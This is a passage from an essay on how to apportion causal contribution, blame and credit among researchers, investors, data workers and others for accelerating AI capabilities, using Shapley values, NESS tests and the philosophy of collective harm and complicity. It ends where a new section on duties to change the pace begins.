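An invented case makes the rules easy to compare. Let R be the researchers, C those who control capital (the executives and investors who buy compute) and D the data workers. Each group can either push hard for a new AI capability or work at its ordinary pace. The table gives v, the number of months earlier the capability arrives than if all three groups worked at their ordinary pace.

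| Who pushes | v, in months |
|---|---|
| R alone | 2 |
| C alone | 0 |
| D alone | 0 |
| R and C | 9 |
| R and D | 3 |
| C and D | 0 |
| R, C and D | 12 |

In this case, more chips and training material have no effect until researchers find methods that use them. New methods help a little on an ordinary budget and a lot on a large one. Because the groups supplying chips, training material and methods all contribute, the capability arrives a year early.

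### Counterfactual contribution and cost share

If N stands for everyone who took part, then

counterfactual contribution of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Without the researchers there would be no speed-up, so they contribute 12 months. Without C, the other two would still gain 3 months, so C contributes 9. Without D, the other two would gain 9, so D contributes 3. The three contributions add up to 24 months, twice the speed-up.

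Dividing each figure by two would make them add up to the total, but this doesn't always work. Sempere points out that Newton and Leibniz each contributed nothing to calculus by this measure, so dividing their figures still gives zero.

Accountants would more naturally divide the result in proportion to cost:

cost share of i = v(N) × cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where cᵢ is what party i cost. If the researchers cost $3 billion, the compute $6 billion and the data work $1 billion, R gets 3.6 months, C gets 7.2 and D gets 1.2. The shares always add up to the total, and the rule needs only a set of accounts, not a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

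Cost share also rewards people who do the work. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere 2020) describes a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours. Peter hears of it and phones Anna, who supplies all the money and hours. In another version, Pamela phones Anna and they each supply half. Most people would give Pamela more credit than Peter. But if the project needed the phone call, Peter's counterfactual contribution is the whole project, the same as Pamela's.

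Under cost share, a party's share can grow because it spends more, even if the extra spending has no effect on the result. If C pays twice as much for the same chips, its share rises from 7.2 months to 9, though the capability arrives on the same day. A published method that costs a developer nothing gets no share. It is also unclear whose costs to count. Developers pay their researchers and data workers, so if a party's cost is what it spends rather than what others spend on it, C gets all 12 months.

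### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a third rule in 1953. Suppose that the parties join one at a time, in a random order, and credit each with what it adds on arrival. The Shapley value is a party's average credit over all the possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With n parties there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so

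Shapley value of i = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

Three parties can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | R adds | C adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, C, D | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| R, D, C | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| C, R, D | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| C, D, R | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| D, R, C | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| D, C, R | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 40 | 25 | 7 |
| Average | 6.67 | 4.17 | 1.17 |

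In the first row, the researchers start and gain 2 months. Capital (C) then raises the gain to 9 months, adding 7, and data workers raise it to 12, adding 3. Each row adds up to 12, so the averages also add up to 12, apart from rounding.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has a certain set of three properties, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value* lists. First, the shares add up to the total, and a party that makes no difference to any combination gets nothing. Second, parties that make the same difference get the same share. Third, if the same parties produce two separate results, each party's share of the combined result is the sum of its shares of the two.

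Most people would readily accept the first two properties, under which Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. The third is harder to defend for causation. Braham and van Hees (2009) object in *Degrees of Causation* that combining two situations can change the causal relations, so there is no reason to expect the shares from each to add.

### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees prefer their own rule, which starts from the NESS test used by legal scholars. Suppose three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Two people would be enough to lift it, but all three do. No single walker was necessary, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody rescued the jogger. Under the NESS test, an action is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning a set of things that happened and were together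 enough to produce the result. Any two walkers form such a set, and each is necessary to it, so all three are causes.

Braham and van Hees count how often each party passes the test:

share of i = kᵢ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

where kᵢ is the number of sufficient sets in which i is necessary. Each walker is necessary in two sets, so each gets a third.

They also give the case of a five-member committee in which a proposal passes if the first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. The first member is necessary in 11 sufficient sets and each of the others in 3, so the first member gets 11/23 of the responsibility and each of the others 3/23. The standard version of the test counts only sets in which every member is necessary, which would give the first member 1/13 and each of the others 3/13. Braham and van Hees reject that version because it would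 give the smallest share to the one person who could have passed the proposal alone.

The rule applies to results that either happen or don't, so anyone using it on the speed of AI development has to choose a threshold. In the three-party case, the choice of threshold greatly changes how responsibility is divided.

| Result to explain | R | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any speed-up at all | 100% | 0% | 0% |
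| At least 3 months | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| At least 9 months | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The full 12 months | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the second row, R with C, R with D and all three together are each enough for 3 months. R is necessary in all three sets. C is necessary only in the first, because when D is present the researchers could reach 3 months without capital. D is likewise necessary only in the second, so the counts are 3 for R, 1 for C and 1 for D. A writer could make data workers look irrelevant by asking about 9 months, or like equal partners by asking about 12.

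### How the parties are drawn

Any rule for dividing a result needs a list of parties, and people have to choose that list. Suppose the researchers in the example are two separate teams, either of which would have been enough. The months in the first table stay the same as long as at least one team pushes, so each team's counterfactual contribution is now zero. C still contributes 9 months and D still contributes 3. By coincidence, the contributions now add up to exactly 12, but the researchers, who found the methods, are credited with none of the months.

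The Shapley value gives each team 2.5 months, so the researchers' total falls from 6.67 to 5. This is because whichever team joins second adds nothing, and C and D more often join after a team has started work. Something similar happens if one counts executives and investors separately instead of together as C, and assumes that capital achieves nothing unless both take part.

| Parties counted | Researchers | Capital | Data workers |
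|---|---|---|---|
| R, C and D | 6.67 | 4.17 | 1.17 |
| Two interchangeable research teams, C and D | 5.00 | 5.50 | 1.50 |
| R, executives, investors and D | 5.33 | 5.67 | 1.00 |

Researchers have the largest share in the first row and capital has it in the other two, although nobody's actions change between rows. Parts that need each other, like the executives and investors, gain by splitting, while parts that can replace each other lose. Sempere's claim that the Shapley value gives people a reason to split into as many parties as possible therefore holds only for the first kind.

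Sempere gives an invented example in which the change is larger. A state government vaccinates 30 per cent of its 10 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the figure to 35 per cent. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, half of the increase, at 40 cents each. Counting the government as ten agencies that are all necessary reduces the charity's value to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each.

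The same arithmetic gives an employer nearly all the credit when many people could fill a job. Suppose a job produces 100 units of benefit and three equally good, otherwise idle applicants want it. The employer's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33. With n applicants, the employer gets n/(n + 1) of the benefit, because it adds the full benefit in every order of joining except those where it comes first. By this rule, a data worker and 99 possible replacements together get about 1 per cent of what the job produces.

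When responsibility is divided equally among firms, a merger changes the shares. Braham and van Hees partly remedy this by counting actions instead of people. In their example, three firms each dump enough poison into a river to kill all the fish, so each gets a third of the responsibility. Then one firm buys another and goes on dumping both poisons. Counting firms would now give the two remaining firms half each, although the same poisons enter the river. Counting acts of dumping gives the merged firm two-thirds, the sum of the two firms' earlier shares.

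This rule works for dumping because the three acts are easy to tell apart. To apply it to AI, somebody would have to decide whether a research team that runs two hundred experiments in a year has acted once or two hundred times, and whether an investor who pays in four instalments has acted once or four times.

### Credit and choice

Sempere recommends the Shapley value for making decisions as well as for giving credit. Suppose twenty people can either join one project worth 100 units, which fails if any of them stays out, or each run their own project worth 10. If all twenty maximize their counterfactual contribution, they join the common project, because each counts the full 100, and together they produce 100 units. If they maximize their Shapley value, each counts only a twentieth of the 100, or 5, so they work alone and produce 200 in total.

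The Shapley value also removes the advantage of waiting, because it ignores who paid first. Otherwise, Alice could wait until Bob had paid his half of their joint project, then claim that her money made all the difference. In AI, a company that buys chips before the right method exists and a researcher who later finds the method could each claim to have supplied the missing piece.

David Manheim describes a related case in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three teams try to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. The chance that a given team will be the only one to succeed is 12.5 per cent, so the three counterfactual contributions add up to 37.5 per cent of a vaccine's value. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 per cent. Funders who used the 37.5 per cent figure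 might refuse to pay for any vaccine. The Shapley value gives each team a third of 87.5 per cent, about 29 per cent.

A commenter replied that 12.5 per cent is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If the others might drop out, the team's counterfactual contribution is higher because it is more likely to be the only one to succeed. The funders would be wrong to assume that the other teams will go ahead while also letting them drop out.

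The same commenter gave a case in which the Shapley value leads to a worse choice. A vaccine is worth 8, each attempt costs 2, and each again has a 50 per cent chance of success. The expected net gain is 2 with one team, 2 with two teams and 1 with three, so the third attempt loses 1. Yet each of the three teams has a Shapley value of one-third after costs, and because this is positive, all three would go ahead. Another commenter answered that a positive value only means an attempt is better than doing nothing, and that each team should compare it with its other options. But a team with no other options would still join, and the expected net gain would fall from 2 to 1.

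Shapley values can also lead to a worse choice when one party decides after another. Suppose Bob has already paid irrevocably, and Alice can either complete the joint project and create 15 units, or spend her $1,000 on another project worth 10. Her Shapley value in the joint project is 7.5, so under a simple application of the rule she should choose the other project, and the world would lose 5 units. This is usually fixed by treating decisions that people have already made as part of the circumstances. Alice is then the only party left, and her Shapley value is 15, which equals her counterfactual contribution, as it always does when only one decision is still open.

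In the three-party case, the capability would arrive 3 months later if the data workers withdrew, 9 months later if capital did, and 10 months later if both did. No group or combination of groups could withdraw and cause a delay equal to any of the Shapley values, which are 6.67, 4.17 and 1.17 months. A data workers' union that wanted to know how much delay a strike would cause should use 3 months, because its Shapley value of 1.17 would understate the delay.

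Manheim had called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation, but after this discussion he agreed that it was "the wrong tool" and edited the post. He still maintained that telling people to estimate counterfactuals better doesn't show them how to cooperate. He also wrote that a large funder that treats other funders' plans as fixed will misjudge its own effect, because they respond to what it does. Frontier developers make the same mistake when they take their rivals' speed as given.

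The Shapley value is also hard to calculate in practice. For five groups, it requires the speed-up from each of 32 combinations, including the one in which nobody takes part, but only the combination with all five has occurred. Calculating one group's counterfactual contribution requires estimating only one hypothetical case, the one without that group, though that may still be difficult.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

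All four rules assume that one party can contribute more than another to the same result. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio denies this in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*. Her example is a bean dish flavoured with cilantro. Beans make up most of the dish, but any kind would do, and the cook used black ones. There is only a little cilantro, but no other herb could replace it. The black beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro closer to being necessary.

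Both closeness to sufficiency and closeness to necessity seem reasonable ways to measure a contribution, and here they give opposite answers. Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between them and concludes that it makes no sense to ask which ingredient contributed more. On this view, something either joins with other causes to produce an outcome or it doesn't. Sartorio is interested in the ethics of war, where some theorists hold that soldiers may attack other soldiers but not civilians because civilians contribute so little to the fighting. If Sartorio is right, these theorists need a different reason, and so does anyone who excuses a data worker only for being a smaller cause of fast AI than an investor.

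Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, use their own paper as an example. Suppose author A had the idea but did almost no work, author B put in the most hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and author C wrote most of the words. All of these facts matter. The others may owe A the most gratitude for the idea, and may also think that A should do the rewriting. But the question of who contributed more only makes sense with a specific measure, such as hours worked or words written, and "amount of causing" is not such a measure.

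One argument against using degrees of causation to divide responsibility is that they are unnecessary. Anyone who claims that one party was more of a cause must have a reason, such as that the party did more to raise the probability of the result. That reason can itself justify holding the party more responsible. For example, we can hold a factory responsible for more of a lake's pollution because it put in more poison, without adding that it was more of a cause.

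Baron and colleagues argue that the measures cannot all be combined into one, citing a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Suppose the three authors rank as follows.

| Measure | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A | B | C |
| Hours | B | C | A |
| Words | C | A | B |

A beats B on two measures out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority of measures gives no overall order. More generally, Arrow proved that no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one complete ranking if it respects unanimous verdicts, compares any two candidates without regard to a third, and doesn't simply follow one measure. A weighted average would produce an order, but someone would have to decide how many words are worth an hour, and that decision could determine who comes first.

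This criticism weakens claims about months less than claims about percentages. Baron and colleagues don't object to "Capital brought the capability forward by 9 months, given what the others did", because it describes how much changed, but they reject statements like "Capital was 35 per cent of the cause". They propose asking instead how much of the result each party caused. That works well for poison in a lake, where each litre came from one factory, but it doesn't divide the 12 months, because 10 of them came only from groups acting together.

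Demirtas (2022) defends the ordinary view in *Causation comes in degrees*. Good philosophical principles often conflict. For example, the utilitarian principle and Kant's categorical imperative sometimes give different answers about whether an act is right, yet hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. So conflict between necessity and sufficiency is weak evidence that degrees of causation are an illusion. Demirtas also argues that the main theories of causation allow for degrees. If causing something means transferring energy to it, one cause can transfer more than another, and if it means raising its probability, one cause can raise it more.

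Demirtas also thinks that giving up degrees of causation would make several common practices hard to explain. People ask whether bad roads or bad driving cause more accidents, and spend money according to the answer. Historians ask whether nationalism did more than militarism to bring about the First World War. Courts may need to know which of two factories polluted a river more. Demirtas accepts that each practice might have another explanation, but thinks it unlikely that all of them could be explained without degrees of causation.

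Demirtas argues that degrees exist but doesn't defend any particular way of measuring them, so the argument can't select one of the four rules. In one of Demirtas's examples, a tank needs ten gallons of water. Suzy has seven gallons, Timmy has three, nobody else has any, and they both pour in what they have. Demirtas thinks Suzy contributed more. The counterfactual rule, the Shapley value and the Braham and van Hees measure all treat the two as equal, because the tank would not have been full if either had held back their water. If each gallon counts as a separate action, the Shapley value and the Braham and van Hees measure give Suzy seven-tenths. The intuition that Suzy did more therefore supports counting gallons instead of people as much as it supports any rule.

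Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, argues that Sartorio's own resources can't explain why causation so widely seems to have degrees. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, add evidence from psychology. In one experiment with businesses that dumped waste, some participants were completely confident that a business was a weak cause. This counts against Baron and colleagues' suggestion that people who give a cause a middling score may only be unsure whether it was a cause. Scores also follow regular patterns. When a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people give the six more of the credit because it was less likely.

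Illari and colleagues think degrees of causation can be useful without a single correct measure. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors, and listing them all wouldn't help anyone decide what to change. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar falls too low needs to know whether yesterday's exercise or this morning's insulin contributed more, and can act on the answer even while scientists disagree about the exact scale. An official who wants to know whether chips or researchers matter more to the pace of AI is in a similar position. But Illari and colleagues concede to Sartorio and to Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility.

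## When a contribution becomes blame or credit

A person can help speed up AI without deserving blame for it, just as a tenant whose new hose bursts can cause a leak without being at fault.

Most accounts of blame look for three things:

- *Causal involvement.* What the person did helped to bring the outcome about.
- *Knowledge or culpable ignorance.* The person knew what the act would contribute to, or would have known after taking reasonable care to find out.
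- *A reasonable alternative.* The person could have done something else without paying an unfair price for it.

The outcome must also be bad. The next few examples therefore assume that faster AI does harm, which many people deny.

### Five people and three conditions

A senior researcher at a frontier developer usually meets all three conditions. The work speeds up AI, perhaps by an hour or two a year, and by much more if it produces an idea that nobody else was close to having. The researcher has probably heard the arguments that fast progress is dangerous, since chief executives in the industry have made them in public. The researcher could also earn a good living elsewhere. It is harder to judge researchers who considered those arguments and rejected them. Someone who studied them carefully and reached the wrong conclusion has a much better excuse than someone who avoided them because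 the job paid well.

An annotator who grades answers for an unnamed client also contributes, but only slightly. Not knowing the client is a limited excuse for annotators who know the answers train chatbots, because they already know the work speeds up AI. Knowing the client would add only which company benefits, and that matters if the concern is about one careless developer. Having no alternative is often a better excuse, because many annotators took the work after losing another job.

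A chief executive knows more than almost anyone about the company's plans and has the most control over them. Executives mostly dispute the third condition, that they had a reasonable alternative. They argue that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. That argument is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks than against a long halt, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training for safety reasons without an agreement.

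A permit officer who must by law approve every complete application knows what a data centre is for. The officer could refuse only by breaking that law or resigning, and a colleague would then issue the permit.

Someone who saves for retirement in an index fund has the easiest alternative of the five, since moving to another fund may take only a few minutes. The saver can also look up which companies the fund owns. The case for blame is weakest on causal involvement, because index funds mostly buy existing shares and nobody could measure one saver's effect on a share price. Anyone who blames the saver has to explain how an act with so little effect can be wrong.

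### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

Many people who contribute to the speed of AI could make the saver's defence:

1. The outcome will be the same whether or not I do this.
2. An act can be wrong because of an outcome only if the outcome would have been better without the act.
3. So my act isn't wrong because of that outcome.

The first premise can be true because someone else would do the same thing, or because one person's effect is too small to matter. Glover (1975) separates these defences and treats "if I don't do it, someone else will" as only one of several. A famous example illustrates the second defence. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one person's plate of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits return, and each takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits leave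 "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

Glover answers with a principle of divisibility, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) lists among the paper's main points. If it takes a hundred acts to do noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm. By this principle, researchers can't dismiss an hour of acceleration just because nobody would notice it.

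Speeding up AI by even an hour can matter a great deal if the stakes are high. Suppose that a one-year delay would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point, and that shorter delays would cut it in proportion. A researcher who brings the field forward by 1.3 hours then raises the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in a million, or about 12,000 expected deaths. If a replacement would have done 90 per cent of the same work, the figure is about 1,200. People who reject the one-point assumption will get a different number, but they need a better reason to reject it than that 1.3 hours is short.

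#### Sets of acts

Derek Parfit thought the second premise was false. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* retells two cases from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, a thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, but is in agony by the end. In the other, ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men are dying of thirst in a desert. A cart will share out whatever water people pour into it, so each pint gives each man one extra drop.

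Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Nefsky asks which acts belong to the set. Each torturer in Parfit's example can reply that turning the dial made no difference to the pain, and so wasn't one of the acts that caused it. The same problem arises with AI. Saying that researchers, investors and officials together make AI arrive sooner doesn't settle whether someone who saves in an index fund is part of that group.

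#### Thresholds

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, attacks the first premise instead. In many cases, most acts make no difference but a few make a large one. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect is one chicken. More generally, if one of n acts triggers a total harm B and nobody knows which, then

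expected harm of one act = (1/n) × B

Suppose a developer tests a model once a month and releases it as soon as it passes. If each of a thousand annotators has a one in a thousand chance of making the model pass a month earlier, each brings the release forward by an expected 43 minutes. The principle of divisibility gives the same share, but Kagan's method derives it from the difference each act might make.

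The formula assumes that a person has no idea where the threshold is. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Mark Budolfson. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. A customer who knew this could be almost certain that buying one more shirt would not change how many he printed. A small buyer in Anthropic's oversubscribed stock-market listing was in a similar position.

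Hedden replies that spare capacity like Richard's moves thresholds further apart without removing them. A less likely trigger may also have a larger effect, which would keep the expected harm about the same. The chance of triggering a threshold becomes negligible only for someone who knows roughly where it is and how many others will act, and few annotators know either. Long-term effects also matter, because lower sales this year can change what people invest in next year.

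The dial is a harder case, because no single torturer seems to trigger anything the victim can feel. Kagan argues that some act must still make a difference. Nefsky objects that the boundary may be vague. Pulling out one hair never makes a man bald, but pulling out enough does, and pain may work the same way. Philosophy, et cetera (2013), a blog that defends the consequentialist side, replies that such cases are misdescribed, because either many acts each make a tiny difference or a few make a large one. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a sharp threshold, but that the victim may not be able to feel it. If only felt pain matters, crossing that threshold may do no harm.

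This objection is weaker for the speed of AI than for pain. A model is released either before or after a safety test is ready, and a few hours could decide which. The objection still applies to vaguer effects of speed, such as how well a society has adapted by the time a new model arrives.

Nefsky's own solution, in *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Someone who pours a pint into the cart helps the thirsty men, even if the men would feel the same without it. James Fanciullo objects in *What is the point of helping?* that this account gives the wrong answer in some cases. He also argues that if people sometimes have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it must be a reason other than helping.

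### Whether blame grows with contribution

If a small contribution can be wrong, a larger one might deserve more blame. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein uses the name Proportionality for the principle that a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their causal contribution to it, other things being equal.

The principle is hard to apply to two pairs of assassins. In the first case, two assassins who don't know about each other both shoot a victim whom one bullet would have killed. In the second, the victim is unusually tough and dies only because both bullets hit. Did each assassin contribute more in the first case or in the second? Bernstein thinks that there are good reasons for both answers and no principled way to choose.

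Either answer makes blame depend partly on luck, because the assassins can't control how tough the victim is. Similarly, two researchers might work equally hard on two promising training methods, with the same hopes and knowledge of the risks, and only one method might work on large models. According to Proportionality, the researcher whose method worked deserves more of the blame for faster AI.

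Bernstein also doubts that any leading theory of causation measures the right thing. A scientist who hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test puts far more energy into it than the politician who sneaks in and presses the launch button. If contribution is measured by energy, the scientist contributed more, although the politician is clearly more responsible.

#### A defence based on sufficiency

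To defend Proportionality, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, measure an act's contribution by how close it comes to being enough on its own. Suppose it takes ten units of a chemical to kill all the fish in a river, and one company dumps nine units while another dumps one. Both acts were necessary, so a measure based on necessity treats the companies as equals. By their measure, the first company contributed much more, which matches most people's view of who is more to blame. An investor who supplies nine-tenths of the money for a training run would likewise be more responsible for it than one who supplies the last tenth.

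Suppose two companies each dump ten units, and then a third does the same. The first two companies' dumping is still as close to being sufficient for the harm as before, so their blame stays the same. On this view, a developer can't reduce its blame for a capability by pointing out that several rivals would also have reached it.

They also answer the puzzle of the assassins. Each assassin contributed more when one bullet was enough. But when both bullets were needed, each assassin could have saved the victim by not shooting, and deserves extra blame for failing to do so. The first consideration makes the one-bullet case worse and the second makes the two-bullet case worse, which explains why people find the cases hard to compare. In the AI industry, those who can prevent an outcome are mostly those whom nobody could quickly replace. The only possible supplier of a vital chip could stop a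 project by refusing to sell, while one of five rival developers usually could not stop a capability from arriving.

#### Demirtas's rejection

Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, accepts that causation comes in degrees but denies that blame is proportional to them. Demirtas considers six measures of causal contribution and gives a counterexample to Proportionality for each. For example, if contribution is measured by how much an act raises the probability of a death, Proportionality implies that a murderer whose poison kills 95 per cent of the time is more to blame than one whose poison kills 65 per cent of the time, even though both victims died.

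Another measure is how hard the person is to replace. Suppose only Suzy is skilled enough to plan to kidnap a well-guarded man, while Billy is one of many gang members who could plan to kidnap an unguarded one. Both plans succeed. Suzy was much harder to replace, but it would be strange to say that kidnapping unguarded people is less blameworthy than kidnapping guarded ones. This doesn't contradict Wu and Gerstenberg's findings about shipbuilders, which concern a good result rather than guilt.

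Demirtas explains the cases that seem to support Proportionality by what people knew, wanted and cared about. A company that dumps nine units of poison probably cares less about the river than one that dumps a single unit. This view and Proportionality would usually lead to the same judgments about AI, because people with large effects on the speed of its development also tend to know more and have more choice. An executive is more to blame than an annotator on either view. The views differ on the two researchers with equal knowledge but unequal luck, whom Demirtas would blame equally.

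### Complicity

People sometimes deserve blame for a wrong that others commit because they knowingly took part in it or helped. This is called complicity. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose *Complicity* (2000) Nefsky discusses at length, thinks that a person takes part in a group's action by intending to do a share of a joint project. The action then belongs to everyone who took part, even those who made no difference. If two friends have a picnic and one spreads the blanket over a gardener's flowers while the other fetches the drinks, both owe the gardener some response.

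On this account, an engineer at Anthropic is accountable for all of Anthropic's models, including those the engineer never worked on. The account is less useful for the speed of the whole industry, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete, and their staff don't intend to do their part in a joint project of making AI arrive sooner. Kutz calls harm of this kind unstructured and gives pollution from traffic as an example. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. That could include an official who knows what a data centre is for and thinks its purpose is harmful.

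Nefsky doubts that taking part is enough for blame. The friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology but did nothing wrong. The torturers differ because they can expect their joint project to cause harm. But if a torturer's turn of the dial couldn't have affected the pain, it is still unclear why that turn was wrong. People who share this doubt will blame someone only if that person's act played some causal role in the harm.

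Björn Petersson defends a causal requirement in *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013). He argues that Kutz and others wrongly equate causing a harm with making a difference to whether it happens. Two people can both cause a death even if neither made a difference, because either one's act would have been enough. Without some causal condition, we also could not decide whose acts belong to an unstructured harm such as overfishing, since the people who overfish share no plan. And when we hold someone to account for an event, we are partly saying that their actions help explain it.

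Suppose an engineer spends a year on a model that the company scraps, and the company releases another model instead. Kutz can hold the engineer accountable for the released model because both models were part of the same project. Petersson can do so only if the scrapped work contributed something, for example by showing colleagues which methods to avoid. People learn something from most failed experiments, so few engineers would escape blame because their work was scrapped.

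### Why blame has no fixed total

Blame does not have a fixed total. Assigning executives 40 per cent of the blame for the speed of AI and investors 30 per cent assumes that it does, which the philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy". The two companies that each dumped enough chemicals to kill the fish can both be fully to blame, and so can a third. As with Zimmerman's people pushing a boulder, acting with others does not reduce anyone's guilt.

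The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have the opposite intuition. They think a voter who helps someone win an election by 11 votes to 0 is less responsible than one who helps someone win by 6 to 5. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest another reason why blame may seem to shrink when many people contribute. When a thousand companies pollute, polluting becomes normal and refusing becomes difficult, which may excuse each company a little. AI staff have a limited excuse for the same reason, since it is harder to object to work that all your colleagues consider harmless.

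Payments, unlike blame, should add up to a fixed total. If cleaning a river costs $10 million, a court needs a rule for dividing that bill among the polluters, even if each is fully to blame. The rules that divide months of acceleration might help settle who should pay for harm from AI, but they can't determine how guilty each party is.

Total blame can also be less than people expect. If every annotator, clerk and saver has a good excuse, their part in the acceleration doesn't make the executives more guilty, and perhaps nobody is to blame for it.

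### Credit for people who think speed is good

If faster AI is good, the same contributions may deserve credit. The argument about small effects also applies to benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If a new AI capability would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, getting it 1.3 hours sooner would save about 90 lives. A researcher who accepts this calculation for benefits can't reject it for harms just because the time is short, or vice versa.

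Motive matters more for credit than for blame. Demirtas discusses Kant's example of a shopkeeper who never overcharges children because a bad reputation would hurt the business. The shopkeeper does the right thing knowingly and freely but deserves less praise than one who does it because it is right. Similarly, an executive who speeds up AI for profit, knowing that it will cure diseases, gets little moral credit for the cures. But if the executive knew that it would kill people, wanting only the profit would be no defence.

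The condition about alternatives also works differently for credit than for blame. Having no reasonable alternative removes both, so the permit officer who had to approve the data centre deserves neither. But a choice that requires a sacrifice earns more credit than an easy one. A researcher who gives up a higher salary to work on AI for medicine deserves more credit than one whose best-paid offer was the same job.

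It is also unclear whether credit grows with contribution. Demirtas imagines Suzy baking a birthday cake while Billy only puts a few cherries on top. Suzy seems to deserve more praise. But suppose Billy worked just as hard, and a demon kept undoing his work until only the cherries were left. Then they seem equally praiseworthy, so Suzy's extra credit at first came from her care and effort. People rarely treat research this way. They usually give the prize to the team whose method works and soon forget a team that worked just as hard on a method that failed.

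Credit need not add up to a fixed total either, unless there is a prize to divide. Dividing it can mislead someone who is deciding what to do. In a case of Parfit's that Kagan cites, five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. The fifth person adds nothing by joining them and could instead save someone else who will otherwise die. But equal shares credit each of the five with five lives, which makes joining seem justified. An engineer who wants AI to cure diseases sooner should therefore ask where an extra engineer is needed, not how much credit a famous team will share.

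### Whether to stigmatise AI staff

Members of an online forum about AI risk have argued over whether to treat people who work for frontier developers as wrongdoers. Supporters of stigma believe this work may kill everyone. They argue that parents would denounce anyone who threatened their children, so critics of AI who stay friendly with its builders look as if they don't believe their own warnings. A decade of polite discussion, including attempts by worried people to change the companies from inside, has not slowed the companies. The staff have heard the arguments, and many are paid enough to want to ignore them. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and an AI catastrophe could kill a thousand times as many, yet only the tobacco industry carries a stigma. The leading supporter would shun staff now but welcome back those who resign and tell the public what they saw.

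The strongest reply accepts that the work could be disastrous but denies that the people doing it are evil. Most of them don't believe it will have terrible effects, so it is unfair to judge their characters as if they did. They may not have taken the arguments seriously enough, but most people share that fault. Calling them evil also ends conversations with the people critics most need to persuade. An AI safety researcher at OpenAI wrote that such attacks, especially comparisons with Nazis, gave no motivation to talk to the attackers, and that radicals often delay the causes they support.

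The dispute is largely about whether staff are to blame for their ignorance. Critics of the staff answered that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud still owes something to its victims, and that people who seek jobs with so much power over others should take more care than people ordinarily do. This second argument is strong against senior staff, but weaker against a junior employee whose respected colleagues have said the work makes the world safer.

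One participant, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, put the chance that this work was a terrible mistake at about 25 per cent but thought it reduced the risk of extinction overall. Someone who gives that estimate can't plead ignorance. The participant's defence is a *justification*, which claims that the act was right, rather than an *excuse*, which admits that the act was wrong but denies blame. Critics can test it by asking whether Anthropic makes other developers more careful, and whether that extra care is worth the speed Anthropic adds.

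Stigma is a blunt form of blame because it falls on everyone with the same employer. The three conditions have to be applied person by person, and they lead to very different judgments of an engineer who protects a model from theft and an executive who decides to build the next one. Several participants preferred to condemn the work itself, or particular acts such as breaking a promise about safety. Critics can then say plainly that the work is wrong while leaving open how much each employee knew and could have done.

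Stigma might not slow AI development, even if it is deserved. It could make recruitment harder, but it could also drive out the most worried employees first. The net effect depends on how many people would refuse the work and how easily developers could replace them.

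## Who has a duty to change the pace

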